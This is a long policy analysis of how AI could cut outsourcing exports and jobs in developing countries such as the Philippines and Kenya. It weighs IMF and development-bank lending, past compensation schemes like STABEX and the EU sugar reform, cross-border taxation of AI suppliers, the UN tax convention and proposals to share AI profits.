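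Poor access to electricity and the internet may not protect these workers from AI. The World Bank's *AI's impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries*, a blog post on a study of 25 countries, predicts that poor connections will slow AI's effects. But Gmyrek and colleagues find that people in the jobs most at risk usually have internet access, even in low-income countries. Poor connections protect exporters even less, because an American client can replace a Kenyan contractor with an AI system that runs entirely in the United States.

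Limited evidence from job advertisements fits this picture. Across 84 economies, ChatGPT's release reduced advertisements for easily automated jobs in high-income countries but had a small and statistically insignificant effect elsewhere. The World Bank found that, after the release, South Asian firms more exposed to AI advertised 1.6% fewer jobs than less exposed ones. The effect was stronger among firms with close links to foreign companies, so a national average would understate the damage to exporters.

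### The case that AI closes the service route

Cheng, research director at Windfall Trust, a non-profit that works on sharing the benefits of AI, makes the pessimistic case. Countries such as South Korea grew richer by moving from farming to simple manufacturing and then to more advanced products. Low wages won them foreign customers at each stage, and workers learned skills they later took to other firms. This path has become harder because manufacturing jobs now peak at much lower incomes than they once did. Some African governments therefore hoped to go straight from farming to office work, which Cheng says pays two to four times as much as manufacturing when the employer is in a rich country.

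AI could block that shortcut by doing the office work more cheaply. Cheng adds that it could also close the way back to manufacturing, because competitive factories would need expensive machines that poor countries cannot afford. The factories and offices that did open would employ fewer people, so fewer would learn skills they could use elsewhere. (Korinek and Stiglitz's terms-of-trade model also predicts that countries selling mainly labour could become poorer.)

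New exporters are likely to suffer first, even if the world market for outsourced services keeps growing. A new firm in Kigali would normally build clients' trust by starting with the simple tasks that AI does best, while an established Indian firm can move its staff to harder work for clients that already trust it.

Low wages offer only limited protection against replacement by AI. Some Kenyans who labelled data for AI companies earned US$1.32–2.00 an hour in 2023, barely above the minimum wage. The World Bank reports that, for models about as capable as the first ChatGPT, the price of a million tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models process) fell from about US$20 in late 2022 to US$0.07 two years later. Clients also pay for checking and for mistakes, so the total cost of using AI has not fallen as fast.

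The evidence for the argument is strongest for small online jobs, because of the 39% fall on the freelance platform. But the World Bank also cites one study that found AI increased offshoring by making workers more productive, and another that found no measurable effect. The first dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about current systems. Cheng relies largely on forecasts, such as a loss of perhaps half a million outsourcing jobs in India over three years. India's five largest IT firms were still adding staff between April and September 2026.

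### The case that cheap AI helps where skills are scarce

Others reply that poor countries have the most to gain from cheap expertise because they have so few experts. Sub-Saharan Africa had 2.9 doctors for every 10,000 people in 2019, against a world average of 16.7. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) says AI could help developing countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century, provided governments quickly improve electricity, internet access, skills and institutions.

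Some experiments have found large gains from AI. In Ghana, a randomised trial found that an AI tutor working by text message raised maths scores by roughly a year's worth of learning, for about US$5 a student. A study of start-ups in middle- and high-income countries found that showing founders how other firms had used AI almost doubled the start-ups' revenue.

Other results are less encouraging. An AI adviser for small businesses in Kenya helped those already doing well but made weaker ones perform worse, because their owners were more likely to follow generic advice that did not suit the business. There is very little good evidence on AI in health care. The World Bank counts only 17 studies, out of 9,762 on AI-based digital health tools, that measured causal effects on health, quality of care or efficiency in low-resource settings.

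Many people whom AI could help cannot use it yet. Gmyrek and colleagues find that AI could help with or take over the tasks of 12% of workers in Mali, but only a tenth of those workers have internet access. By April 2025, only 0.7% of internet users in low-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with nearly 25% in high-income ones. Even in the World Bank's most optimistic scenario, AI would raise potential growth during the 2020s only from 4.1% to 4.9% a year in developing countries, compared with a rise from 1.2% to 3.6% in advanced economies.

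Both sides could be right, because the losses and gains would fall on different people. A farmer with better advice may grow more, and a child with an AI tutor may learn more, but neither gain replaces the dollars that exporters earn or the tax withheld from call-centre workers' pay. Much of the early gain would go to small businesses that pay little tax, so a country could become better off while its government had less money.

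The government would also have to pay for some of these gains in advance. The World Bank recommends investing in electricity and broadband and cutting taxes on phones and computers. Kenya removed its 16% VAT on mobile handsets in 2009, and a study by Deloitte and the mobile operators' trade body found that purchases rose by 200%. The operators had an interest in that result. Even if the figure is right, the treasury lost the VAT immediately and would recover it through income tax only if people used their phones to find or create registered jobs.

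## Emergency loans and compensation for lost export income

A country that runs short of dollars can borrow from the IMF, the development banks and friendly central banks. If the Philippines lost half of its outsourcing exports, these lenders could probably replace the missing dollars for a year or two. The country would have to repay the loans, so they would work well only if its exports recovered or it soon found something else to sell. Grants suit a permanent loss better. Rich countries have occasionally paid them, but nobody has set up a scheme for work lost to AI.

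### What the Philippines could borrow

The IMF limits most loans to a percentage of the borrower's quota, which is its financial stake in the organisation. The IMF gives the Philippine quota as 2,042.9 million special drawing rights, its unit of account. That is about US$2.8 billion at the exchange rate in the IMF's *Jamaica* (2026), a request for an emergency loan after a natural disaster. Half of the country's outsourcing exports are worth about US$16.8 billion a year, or US$1.4 billion a month.

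| Source of money | Most the Philippines could draw (US$ billion) | Months of lost exports covered | How it pays | Repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF rapid financing, one year | 1.4 | 1 | One payment, weeks to months after a request | 3¼–5 years |
| IMF stand-by loan, normal yearly limit | 5.5 | 4 | Instalments, after reviews | 3¼–5 years |
| IMF loans, normal total limit | 16.6 | 12 | Instalments over several years | Up to 10 years |
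| Chiang Mai swaps without an IMF programme | 9.1 | 7 | Dollars in exchange for pesos | Up to 2 years |
| Chiang Mai swaps with an IMF programme | 22.8 | 16 | Dollars in exchange for pesos | Up to 3 years |
| Development-bank budget loans, as in 2020 | 2.5 | 2 | Weeks to months | Usually 10 years or more |

The first three rows overlap, as do the two for Chiang Mai. The country's net loss of dollars is about half its export loss, so each loan would cover the net loss for about twice as long.

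Rapid financing is the simplest IMF loan. The IMF sometimes asks for policy changes beforehand but holds no reviews afterwards. The IMF's *The Rapid Financing Instrument (RFI)* (2025) says the loan is for countries whose need is "transitory and limited" or that cannot manage a full economic programme. A stand-by loan is larger, but the government must agree on a programme and keep to it to receive each instalment. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The IMF and Climate Change* gives the normal limits as 200% of quota a year and 600% in total, but the IMF can lend more. In February 2026 Argentina owed 1,311% of its quota, according to the IMF. The same percentage of the Philippines' quota would be about US$36 billion.

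The Chiang Mai Initiative is an agreement among the Southeast Asian countries, China, Japan and South Korea to swap dollars for a member's own currency in a crisis. A member can draw 40% of its maximum without an IMF programme. But no member has used the arrangement since it took its present form in 2010, so nobody knows how quickly the other members would provide the dollars.

IMF loans normally go to the central bank. In the IMF's *Transcript of a Teleconference with Journalists on the "Trade Integration Mechanism"* (2004), a journalist asked whether countries hurt by trade reform could use IMF money to build roads or retrain workers. Hans Peter Lankes, an IMF official, replied that the money was for strengthening reserves, which would make the adjustment "somewhat less-harsh".

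Budget loans from the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank go to the treasury, so the government can spend them on income support. In April and May 2020, the two banks approved US$2.5 billion of such loans to the Philippines for the pandemic. In the stress test, the treasury's cost is about US$2.8 billion in the third year. Loans of that size would cover most of this cost but replace only two months of lost exports.

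A government can also arrange a loan in advance and draw on it after a disaster. The Philippines had a US$500 million credit line of this kind with the World Bank in 2011 and drew on it within weeks of a deadly tropical storm. The trigger was an official declaration of a calamity. Cancelled call-centre contracts would not meet that condition, so the World Bank and the government would have to agree on a new trigger before the jobs were lost.

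### Why the limits mean less elsewhere

Under its normal limits, the IMF can lend India up to about US$107 billion in total, enough to replace half of India's IT export income for 11 months. The IMF is unlikely to lend that much, since the amount is nearly twice what Argentina, its largest borrower, owed in early 2026. India's own reserves are more than six times the limit. If India opened talks with the IMF, as in Citrini's scenario, the main benefit might be to reassure other lenders.

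Poorer countries can get cheaper loans. The IMF's *The Rapid Credit Facility (RCF)* (2025) describes a single emergency payment that countries start repaying after five and a half years and finish repaying within ten. The very poorest pay no interest. During the pandemic, the IMF raised the total a country could owe under the facility's main window from 100% of quota to 150%, and according to Channel Africa, it will return the limit to 100% in two steps by 2028. Kenya could then still owe up to about US$735 million, nearly twice its outsourcing industry's annual sales, but that total would include what it still owes on its pandemic loan.

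The IMF's emergency loans require an urgent shortage of foreign currency. If service exports never grow in Kenya or Rwanda, neither country will have a sudden shortage to show the IMF, however much it spent preparing for that growth.

### Temporary and permanent losses

Suppose the Philippines has lost half of its outsourcing exports and is short of US$8.4 billion a year on the net measure. The IMF lends it the normal total of US$16.6 billion in two equal payments, at the start of years one and two. The IMF would have to make an exception to its yearly limit to do this. On stand-by terms, the government repays each half between 3¼ and 5 years after receiving it.

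If the exports return in the third year, the country can repay the loan out of restored earnings. If they never return, it still lacks US$8.4 billion in the fifth year and must also repay about US$8.3 billion, plus interest. The loan has then moved part of the shortage from the first two years to the fifth, doubling that year's shortage. A ten-year loan would reduce the repayments to perhaps US$3–4 billion a year but spread them over a longer period.

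A loan can still help with a permanent loss if the country adjusts before repayments begin. If new exports, or lower imports as the peso weakens, close a third of the original gap each year, the country needs US$8.4 billion in the first year, US$5.6 billion in the second and US$2.8 billion in the third. The total, US$16.8 billion, is almost exactly the IMF's normal limit. If closing the gap takes five years instead, the total rises to about US$25 billion.

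The right instrument therefore depends on how long the loss is expected to last. Rapid financing and currency swaps are suitable if a recession in America leads clients to postpone orders for a year. If clients have replaced agents with AI and the country needs several years to develop other exports, the IMF's ten-year Extended Fund Facility is the better choice. Most current borrowers seem to have longer-term problems. In the February 2026 list, 16 countries have extended loans and only one, Armenia, has a stand-by arrangement. If other exports are unlikely to fill the gap, the country needs grants or lower imports, because it could not afford to repay a loan on any schedule.

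Governments will have to decide whether to borrow before they know how long the loss will last. The IMF's *Review of the Compensatory Financing Facility* (2004) cites research showing that, for most of the commodities studied, half of a typical price shock remained after five years, by which time the borrower would have had to repay a loan from the facility in full. Work lost to AI seems even less likely to return than commodity prices are to recover, since AI systems are getting cheaper and better. Some work may return, as when Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again, but a finance ministry should not borrow on the assumption that most of it will.

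### Two formulas for compensation

The IMF created the Compensatory Financing Facility in 1963 to lend to countries whose export earnings fell temporarily for reasons outside their control. It measured the loss against average export earnings over five years, using figures for the bad year and the two years before it, and officials' forecasts for the two years after. The average was geometric, meaning the fifth root of the five figures multiplied together.

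The European Community's STABEX scheme, which ran from 1975 to 2000, compensated African, Caribbean and Pacific countries for lost earnings from farm exports such as cocoa and coffee, mostly with grants. It originally compared each year's earnings with the average of the previous four years.

The table applies both formulas to a country whose earnings fall from 100 to 50. It leaves out the limits that both schemes placed on payments.

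| What happens to earnings | IMF formula | Original STABEX formula |
|---|---|---|
| They recover after one year | 37 | 50 |
| They stay at 50 | 16, then 7, then nothing | 50, 38, 25 and 13 over four years |

The IMF's formula provided smaller loans when export earnings fell permanently, because forecasts of low earnings pulled down the average. This made sense for a lender that wanted to be repaid. A country losing outsourcing work would do better with the STABEX pattern, in which payments start large and shrink as the country adjusts.

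STABEX worked much less well than intended. The Community set aside more than 5 billion ECU (the euro's predecessor) for it, but in 1980 and 1981 the claims were so large that the scheme paid only about half of them. Payments often arrived a year or more after the loss, sometimes when prices had already recovered. European Sources Online reports that the European Commission later admitted it could not reconstruct what had happened to the money. There is therefore no reliable way to tell how much of it helped the farmers who had lost income.

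The IMF facility lent to both the Philippines and India in 1991. The Philippines drew about 63% of its quota in February, partly because oil had become more expensive. India drew about 61% of its quota in three payments. A loan of the same share of the Philippines' current quota would be about US$1.7 billion.

In 2000 the IMF tightened the rules to require either a full IMF programme or a balance of payments that was sound apart from the temporary loss. No country borrowed from the facility again. After the attacks of September 2001, the IMF projected export losses averaging more than half of IMF quota in 19 countries, many of them dependent on tourism. Most of the middle-income countries used their reserves or borrowed elsewhere. At least one asked about the facility, but IMF staff judged that the country had deeper problems, and it did not want the conditions of a full programme.

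The IMF abolished the facility in 2009. Its Exogenous Shocks Facility for low-income countries took effect in 2006, but no country had used it by 2008, according to the IMF's *Proposed Reforms to the Exogenous Shocks Facility* (2008). A new facility for AI-related losses could also go unused if its eligibility rules were similarly strict.

### When the textile quotas ended

The end of textile quotas is a closer parallel to AI, because the loss of export income was expected to be permanent. For decades rich countries had limited how much clothing and cloth they imported from each developing country. These limits protected weaker exporters from Chinese competition until the last quotas ended on 1 January 2005.

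Trade shifted quickly after an early round of the reform, in which the United States freed a group of products from quotas in 2002. According to the IMF's *Fund Support for Trade-Related Balance of Payments Adjustments* (2004), Philippine exports of those products to the United States fell by 58% in value between the first nine months of 2001 and the same months of 2003, while China's almost tripled.

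The IMF responded in April 2004 with the Trade Integration Mechanism, a promise about its existing loans rather than a separate fund. The IMF would allow for the expected loss when it set the size of a country's loan. If the loss turned out larger, the IMF could quickly add up to 10% of the country's quota. Lankes estimated that 48 countries might borrow at most US$1.45 billion in total.

UNIDO's *Other trade-related activities* lists only Bangladesh, the Dominican Republic and Madagascar as users of the IMF's Trade Integration Mechanism. The IMF approved US$78 million for Bangladesh in July 2004, five months before the clothing quotas ended, and paid the first US$26 million in 2005, according to its *Press Release No. 05/154* (2005). Bangladesh's clothing exports then grew. The IMF was able to arrange the loan before the shock because governments had announced the end of the quotas ten years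 earlier, whereas clients who switch to AI will give much less notice.

The Bretton Woods Project complained in *IMF Trade Integration Mechanism* (2004) that the mechanism offered no new money and might lead to further demands for economic reform. Lankes accepted that it was not a separate facility, but said the quick top-up should not bring extra conditions. The underlying loan already had conditions. The money went into reserves, so a dismissed garment worker could benefit only indirectly, if the economy did better as a result.

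### What sugar workers received

The European Union (EU) did more for workers when it reformed its sugar market. It had bought fixed amounts of sugar from 18 African, Caribbean and Pacific countries at high guaranteed prices, an arrangement it ended in 2009. In 2006 it earmarked €1.284 billion in grants to help those countries adapt over eight years.

Mauritius had held about 38% of the sugar quotas. According to *EU support to economic reform in Mauritius* (Apiko and Woolfrey, 2021), the EU allocated the country about €281 million from 2007 to 2013, on top of €6.5 million in 2006. The money went to the government's budget, and part of each payment depended on targets agreed with the EU, such as the number of workers who had received their retirement packages.

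Those packages were open to women from age 45 and men from 50. They included cash and a plot of land with roads and services, and the country also offered retraining. The government expected about 6,000 people to accept, but 8,493 did. The estimated cost rose from €47 million to €97 million, roughly €11,400 a worker. By late 2019, 95% of the people who had left under this scheme and three related ones held the deeds to their land.

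Trinidad and Tobago had less success with the same kind of aid. Sykes and Seepersad (2017), in *Evaluation of the European Union Budget Support Programmes*, found that the country met every target and received its money from a €75 million allocation on schedule. Yet by 2016, more than a decade after deciding to leave the sugar industry, the government had completed residential leases for only 4,098 of 8,855 former sugar workers. Former workers could also apply for two-acre farm plots, but a survey in October 2015 found that only about 8% of the plots were being farmed.

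The targets help explain how both results were possible. One required the government to offer leases to 5,000 former workers, which it could do without anyone farming the land. A scheme for outsourcing workers should therefore make payment depend on money reaching the workers' accounts, which a lender can check.

Sykes and Seepersad also credit retraining with helping former workers find jobs, because unemployment kept falling. But oil and gas were driving economic growth of about 8% a year, so many of these workers might have found jobs without retraining.

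The bigger obstacle to copying the sugar scheme is its cost. Giving all 945,000 workers in the Philippine stress test packages like those in Mauritius would cost nearly €11 billion. The EU's entire sugar budget would come to about €1,360 per worker. The EU also had a clear reason to pay, because it had caused the loss by changing its own law. No government has accepted similar responsibility for losses caused by companies replacing foreign contractors with AI.

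### Proposals in 2025 and 2026

As of early December 2026, there was no known proposal for an IMF or development-bank facility tied to AI job losses. The IMF's managing director came closest to the subject in October. In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Georgieva (2026) warns that AI could reduce labour income and erode the tax base, and offers advice, training for officials and, when necessary, financial support "within our core macroeconomic mandate". This suggests that an affected country would have to use the IMF's existing loan facilities.

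Several recent ideas and schemes come close without filling the gap:

- **A temporary IMF window:** From September 2022 to March 2024, the IMF let countries borrow up to an extra 50% of quota because of food shortages or expensive food and fertiliser. It could create a similar window for lost service exports, worth about US$1.4 billion to the Philippines.
- **Long IMF loans:** The Resilience and Sustainability Facility lends for 20 years, with nothing to repay for the first ten and a half. That would suit a slow adjustment, but the facility is for climate change and pandemic preparedness, and the usual amount is 75% of quota.
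- **New reserve assets:** CEPR's *An SDR Playbook for the IMF*, from an American think tank, proposes approving issues of special drawing rights in advance for use in crises. When the IMF issued US$650 billion of them in 2021, countries received them within three weeks, with no conditions and nothing to repay, as CEPR points out. The IMF divides them by quota, though, so the Philippines would get about US$2.8 billion from an issue of that size whether it had lost any jobs or not.
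- **A global AI fund:** A UN report discusses a fund that would help countries build and use AI. It would not compensate them for lost work.
- **Philanthropy:** The OpenAI Foundation has pledged US$250 million for workers and economies that AI disrupts, according to fundsforNGOs' *OpenAI Foundation Pledges $250M to Address AI-Driven Workforce Disruption* (2026). If it all went to the 945,000 Filipinos in the stress test, each would get about US$265.

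Lenders can act quickly when they agree that a shock is serious. Within months of the start of the 2026 war in the Middle East, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank set up a US$10 billion facility for risks from the conflict, according to fundsforNGOs (2026).

### Moral hazard, debt and proof

Critics of compensation worry about moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the losses. In the IMF's 2000 review of its compensatory facility, some board members argued that large upfront payments weaken the incentive to reform. A Philippine government that expected a rescue, for example, might put off extending VAT. Some board members raised a similar worry about the textile mechanism. IMF staff replied that a country qualified only after other countries had changed their trade rules, and had to adopt suitable policies to get the money.

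The first half of that reply also applies to AI, since the Philippine government cannot make an American bank buy software. But a government does control how well it prepares, so a lender could offer contingent credit only to governments that keep usable records of outsourcing workers and have a way to pay them.

Debt is a harder problem for the Philippines. Borrowing the full US$16.6 billion from the IMF would add about 3.6% of GDP to its external debt. Supporters of such loans usually reply that not borrowing may be worse, because a sudden cut in imports would shrink the economy and raise the debt ratio anyway. Any of the loan that stays in the central bank's reserves can also be used for repayment. These arguments justify a loan while the country adjusts, but not one that pays for the same imports year after year.

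Proving that AI caused a loss of export income may be impossible, but a lender does not need that proof. IMF staff said in 2004 that the effects of trade reform were often hard to separate from other influences, even though the reforms had published dates. Similarly, an outsourcing client that leaves Cebu may be responding to AI, a proposed American tax and a cheaper offer from Colombia. On the cause of the fall in exports, the old compensatory facility required only that it be largely outside the government's control, and all three would meet that condition. The facility also subtracted gains in other exports, so a boom in Philippine electronics could have reduced or eliminated the payment.

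A test based on exports would miss the harm if Philippine firms kept their clients but replaced their own agents with AI, because exports may hold steady while hundreds of thousands of people lose their jobs. The IMF could not lend in that case, since its rules allow it to lend only to a country with a balance of payments need. A development bank could instead lend to the treasury and release the money when the number of outsourcing workers paying social security contributions fell by an agreed amount. The bank would not have to decide whether AI caused the fall. It also would not have to wait for annual job counts, because the Social Security System already collects contribution records every month.

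## Taxing AI suppliers and sharing AI profits across borders

A country that lost outsourcing work to AI would need fewer loans and grants if it could tax the companies that gained, but it usually cannot. When an American company replaces a Manila call centre with an American AI service, the buyer, the seller and the profit are all in the United States. No existing tax would give the Philippines a share, and neither would the treaty governments are negotiating at the United Nations.

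### Where the money goes

Suppose an insurer in Ohio pays a Manila contact centre US$20,100 a year for one agent's work, the average implied by IBPAP's figures. It then switches to an AI service that costs US$10,000 a year, saving US$10,100. The American supplier keeps a fifth of its fee, US$2,000, as profit.

If both keep the money as taxable profit, the US federal government collects about US$2,500 more a year at its 21% corporate tax rate. The Philippine treasury loses about US$600 (₱38,500 at 63.8 pesos to the dollar) in income tax and VAT if the agent finds no other work. The American gain would be smaller if competition forced the insurer to cut premiums, but the Philippines would still have nothing to tax.

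Most of the gain in this example goes to the client, so a tax on AI companies' profits would miss five-sixths of the gain, even if every country agreed to the tax.

### Which taxes reach which sales

VAT is charged where the buyer is located. Since June 2025 the Philippines has charged 12% on digital services supplied to consumers in the country, wherever the supplier is based, according to PwC's *Tax Alert No. 33*. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google's Asian arm had registered to pay it by that September, according to Manila Bulletin's *BIR collects ₱2.8 billion from new digital service VAT levy* (2025). The insurer in Ohio is not a Philippine consumer, so the tax does not apply to its purchase. For the same reason, fees that local agencies earn from foreign clients may be zero-rated, as DivinaLaw's *Revenue Memorandum Circular No. 59-2026* (2026) notes.

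The customer deducts a withholding tax on service fees before sending the payment abroad, so the government can collect it only from customers within its jurisdiction. Philippine law taxes foreign companies at 25% of their gross income from Philippine sources, but the tax treaty with the United States generally exempts an American company's business profits unless the company has an office or other fixed base in the Philippines.

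A digital services tax is a percentage of the revenue a company earns from users in the country. Kenya's similar tax on foreign digital suppliers comes to 3% of their sales there. The Philippines has no such tax.

| Sale by an American AI supplier | Philippine VAT | Withholding tax on the fee | Digital services tax, if the Philippines had one |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the Ohio insurer | None | None | None |
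| To a Manila contact centre that serves Ohio | Exempt or refundable | Usually barred by the treaty | Possible |
| To a Philippine bank | 12% | Usually barred by the treaty | Possible |
| To a Philippine household | 12% | Impractical to collect | Possible |

The global minimum tax doesn't fill the gap. It is meant to make large multinationals pay at least 15% on their profits in each country. If they pay less, the country where the profit arises can collect the difference as a top-up tax, and if it doesn't, the parent company's country or other countries can. A deal that more than 140 governments reached in January 2026 exempts American groups from collection by those other countries because the United States has its own minimum taxes. American groups still owe any top-up tax that the country where they earn the profit imposes.

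A Philippine top-up tax could therefore raise money from foreign-owned contact centres. The firm in the earlier example has revenue of ₱100 million, a payroll of ₱44 million, a profit of ₱14 million and a tax holiday. The rules for 2026 exclude profit equal to 9.4% of payroll, which leaves about ₱9.9 million and a tax of roughly ₱1.5 million (ignoring a smaller exclusion for equipment). But this works only while the profit arises in the Philippines. The country has no claim to a top-up on the AI supplier's profit, which arises in the United States.

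### Why taxing AI at home doesn't replace lost exports

Filipinos would have to buy an extra ₱321,000 of foreign AI services a year, taxed at 12%, to replace the ₱38,500 that one average agent pays in income tax and VAT. In the stress test, half the industry's jobs disappear and the government loses ₱36 billion a year in income tax and VAT. Replacing that would take about ₱300 billion of new purchases a year.

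The digital VAT raised ₱17.5 billion in the first half of 2026, or 0.9% of the tax bureau's collections, according to Xinhua's *Philippine digital service tax collections hit 307 mln USD in H1* (2026). That implies taxed purchases of about ₱146 billion in six months, including advertising, films and cloud storage as well as AI. At that pace the tax would raise about ₱35 billion a year, well above the Department of Finance's forecast of ₱102 billion over 2025–2029, or about ₱20 billion a year, reported by Inquirer Plus. The ₱35 billion is almost the amount lost in the stress test, but the government is already spending this revenue, so the tax would have to raise about twice as much to cover the loss.

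The treasury also gains less than it collects. About 41% of collections in the early months came from sales to businesses, based on Inquirer Plus's figures, and many businesses can subtract the VAT they pay on purchases from the VAT they owe on sales. A family that pays for a chatbot by eating out less may also pay no more VAT than before.

Even if the tax raised enough, the shortage of dollars would get worse, because buying another ₱300 billion of foreign AI services would send about US$4.7 billion a year abroad, on top of the net US$8.4 billion the country would already be losing. The digital VAT cannot replace an export industry, but it is still worth having because without it foreign suppliers would have an advantage over local ones.

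### Why India dropped its levy

India tried taxing foreign digital companies directly. In 2016 it introduced a 6% "equalisation levy" on payments to foreign companies for online advertising, and in 2020 it added a 2% levy on foreign companies' online sales of goods and services to Indians. At its peak the levy raised roughly ₹40 billion a year, about 7% of the income tax that India's technology workers would pay if they all earned ₹15 lakh.

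The United States concluded in January 2021 that the 2% charge discriminated against American companies. It drew up tariffs on Indian goods such as shrimp and basmati rice, intended to collect about US$55 million a year, roughly what the levy cost those companies. It suspended the tariffs while countries negotiated a global deal. India abolished the 2% charge in August 2024, saying it was ambiguous and a burden to comply with. It ended the 6% charge on 1 April 2025, the day before President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman cited uncertainty in the world economy as the reason.

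The concession was sensible for India because the levy raised little and India's exports to the United States were too large to put at risk. But it gave India little protection. By the end of August 2025, American tariffs on many Indian goods had reached 50%, partly because India was buying Russian oil.

Other countries have given way too. Canada cancelled its digital services tax in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it. That August, Trump threatened countries that kept such taxes with new tariffs and limits on exports of American chips. In October, Malaysia and Cambodia promised in trade agreements not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies.

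In February 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorise them. The United States can still impose tariffs under the law it used to prepare tariffs against India. That law requires an investigation first, so the threat would take longer to carry out, but a Philippine digital services tax would still be risky. The country's VAT is safer because it charges local and foreign suppliers the same rate.

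### The UN tax convention in December 2026

Smaller countries would be less exposed if many of them adopted the same tax. That is one attraction of the UN Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation, which African governments led by Nigeria have pushed for since 2022. In *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*, Bajpai (2026) reports that negotiators are meeting in Nairobi from 30 November to 10 December 2026, with three more sessions due in 2027 before the texts go to the General Assembly that September. Countries must then ratify them, so the treaty is unlikely to bring in revenue before 2028.

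One of the two protocols to the UN's draft tax convention covers services sold across borders. Under the July draft, as described in EY's *UN releases draft Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation* (2026), customers' countries could tax fees for services, insurance premiums and "automated digital services" (services supplied online with minimal human involvement). For these digital services, a country could base its claim on the location of consumers, users or the data that users generate. The protocol would also cover digital services taxes and equalisation levies, but not VAT.

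The draft leaves the maximum tax rates blank. Latif (2026), in *Submission Related to Workstream 1*, proposes 5% for automated digital services and 12% for professional services. Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, writes in its *Fifth Session Summary Report* (2026) on the August talks that the African Group, which represents 54 countries, wants the text to name AI services and to cover those with no human involvement.

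Even if every country signed this draft, the Philippines would get nothing from the sale in Ohio. The G-24 (2026), a group of developing countries, argues that the provider's country and the customer's country both have a legitimate claim to tax services, but in this case both are the United States. Lawyers might argue that recordings of Filipino agents helped train the AI system, but the draft refers to data from the service's users, and delegates have not yet agreed on how to define such data.

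The protocol could even cost outsourcing countries money. Suppose a client's country taxed a US$100 fee to a Manila contact centre at Latif's 12% rate. The tax would take US$12 of the firm's US$14 profit on that fee. A tax on net profit would do much less harm. Under a formula that the UN's model treaty uses for digital services, the client's country would tax 30% of the US$14 and, at a 25% rate, collect about US$1.05. The July draft lets companies choose to be taxed on their net profit but replaces that formula with a "reasonable allocation", which could be read in many ways. A firm on a tax holiday would bear either tax in full, since it has no Philippine tax bill to offset.

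The contact centre might escape the tax, because the draft also counts the country where people physically do the work as a source of the income. Delegates disagree about which country should have priority when several count as sources.

*The UN Tax Convention draft protocol on cross-border services*, an analysis by the tax research centre ICTD, finds that countries that sell more services than they buy have the least direct reason to sign the protocol. India and the Philippines have nevertheless supported much of it. In August, India opposed letting countries opt out of its main provisions, and the Philippines broadly backed a duty to bring existing tax treaties into line with the convention.

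The protocol's effect may depend on those existing treaties. ICTD calculates that they cover 81% of the world's imports of services, but only 11% of low-income countries' imports. If the protocol did not override them, it would change little for most trade, though Rwanda could still benefit. *The UN Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation Protocols* (2026), a paper from the South African think tank SAIIA, says the protocol should either override the treaties automatically or set up a quick way to amend them. But at the end of the first week in Nairobi, Ireland said on behalf of all 27 EU members that protocols should be optional, according to Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025).

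Rich countries object mainly to taxing fees without allowing for costs, and the contact-centre example supports their objection. American businesses have made the same complaint for years. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments to U.N. re Proposed Article xx* (2024) warned that taxes of this kind would lead to more double taxation. African governments reply that they lack the staff to audit a foreign company's costs, so a tax on the whole fee is the only kind they can collect.

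The United States, one of eight countries that voted against the negotiators' mandate, has left the talks and says it will reject the result. If it stays out, the treaty would not bind the country where many of the biggest AI suppliers are based. Africa Confidential's *African negotiators claim ground in global tax battle* (2026) judged the August session a procedural gain for African governments but no breakthrough on who may tax what.

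### The case for sharing the profits

If the Philippines cannot tax the gains, it can only ask for a share of them. The best argument for giving it a share is that the gains are large enough to compensate the losers. In the Ohio example, the insurer and the AI supplier together gain US$12,100 a year, while an agent who moves to a factory job loses about US$3,300 in take-home pay. The companies could make up that loss in full and still keep nearly three-quarters of their gain.

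Cheng argues that countries with a meaningful share of the AI industry can use the wealth it creates to support their own workers, but developing countries may have no such wealth. AI companies have also trained their models on writing, pictures and recordings from around the world, usually without paying the people who made them.

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Companies might agree to this early, while such profits are unlikely and the promise's expected cost is low. In the paper's example, a company gives away none of its annual profit up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profit between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of profit between 1% and 10%, and 50% of profit above 10%.

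World output is now about US$120 trillion, so the promise would take effect once a company's profit reached US$120 billion. A company with a profit of US$200 billion would give only US$800 million. The scheme is designed for a world in which a few AI companies dominate the economy. It would do little for Manila if AI replaced call centres in 2028 while competition kept AI suppliers' profits down.

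In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a faster-acting alternative, a levy of perhaps 3% on AI companies' revenue. In the stress test, paying the 945,000 dismissed Filipinos half their old wages for a year would cost about US$3.3 billion. A 3% levy on US$109 billion of AI revenue would cover that if all the money went to the Philippines. But Amodei was describing a tax that a government would collect and redistribute, and governments normally spend tax revenue at home.

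The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, has instead backed a global fund. It has supported the Windfall Trust, where Cheng works, in developing a safety net for anyone in the world who loses their job to AI.

Other proposals would pay everyone a basic income funded by AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded World, which scans people's eyes to prove that each account belongs to a different person. Its founders said in 2023 that it might eventually show a way to pay such an income.

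Cash from abroad would help with two problems, because it reaches people directly and brings in dollars. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger et al., 2022) studied one-off payments of about US$1,000 to more than 10,000 poor households in rural Kenya. Each dollar raised local economic activity by about US$2.50, and families that received no money also benefited. The effect would probably be smaller in Manila, where people spend more of their money on goods from elsewhere.

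However, equal payments are a very expensive way to compensate one industry. Filipinos make up about 1.4% of the world's population, so a fund that paid everyone the same would need to distribute about US$230 billion a year for US$3.3 billion to reach the Philippines. Most of that US$3.3 billion would go to people who had never worked in a call centre.

### The case against

Promises to share future profits are hard to enforce. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that to go to the non-profit that controlled the company. It dropped the caps in a reorganisation in October 2025, and the non-profit received a stake of about 26% instead. That stake could be worth more than the original promise, but the company changed the terms before paying anything out, and no government counting on the money could have stopped it. A company that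 kept such a promise would also have less to invest than a rival that had never made one.

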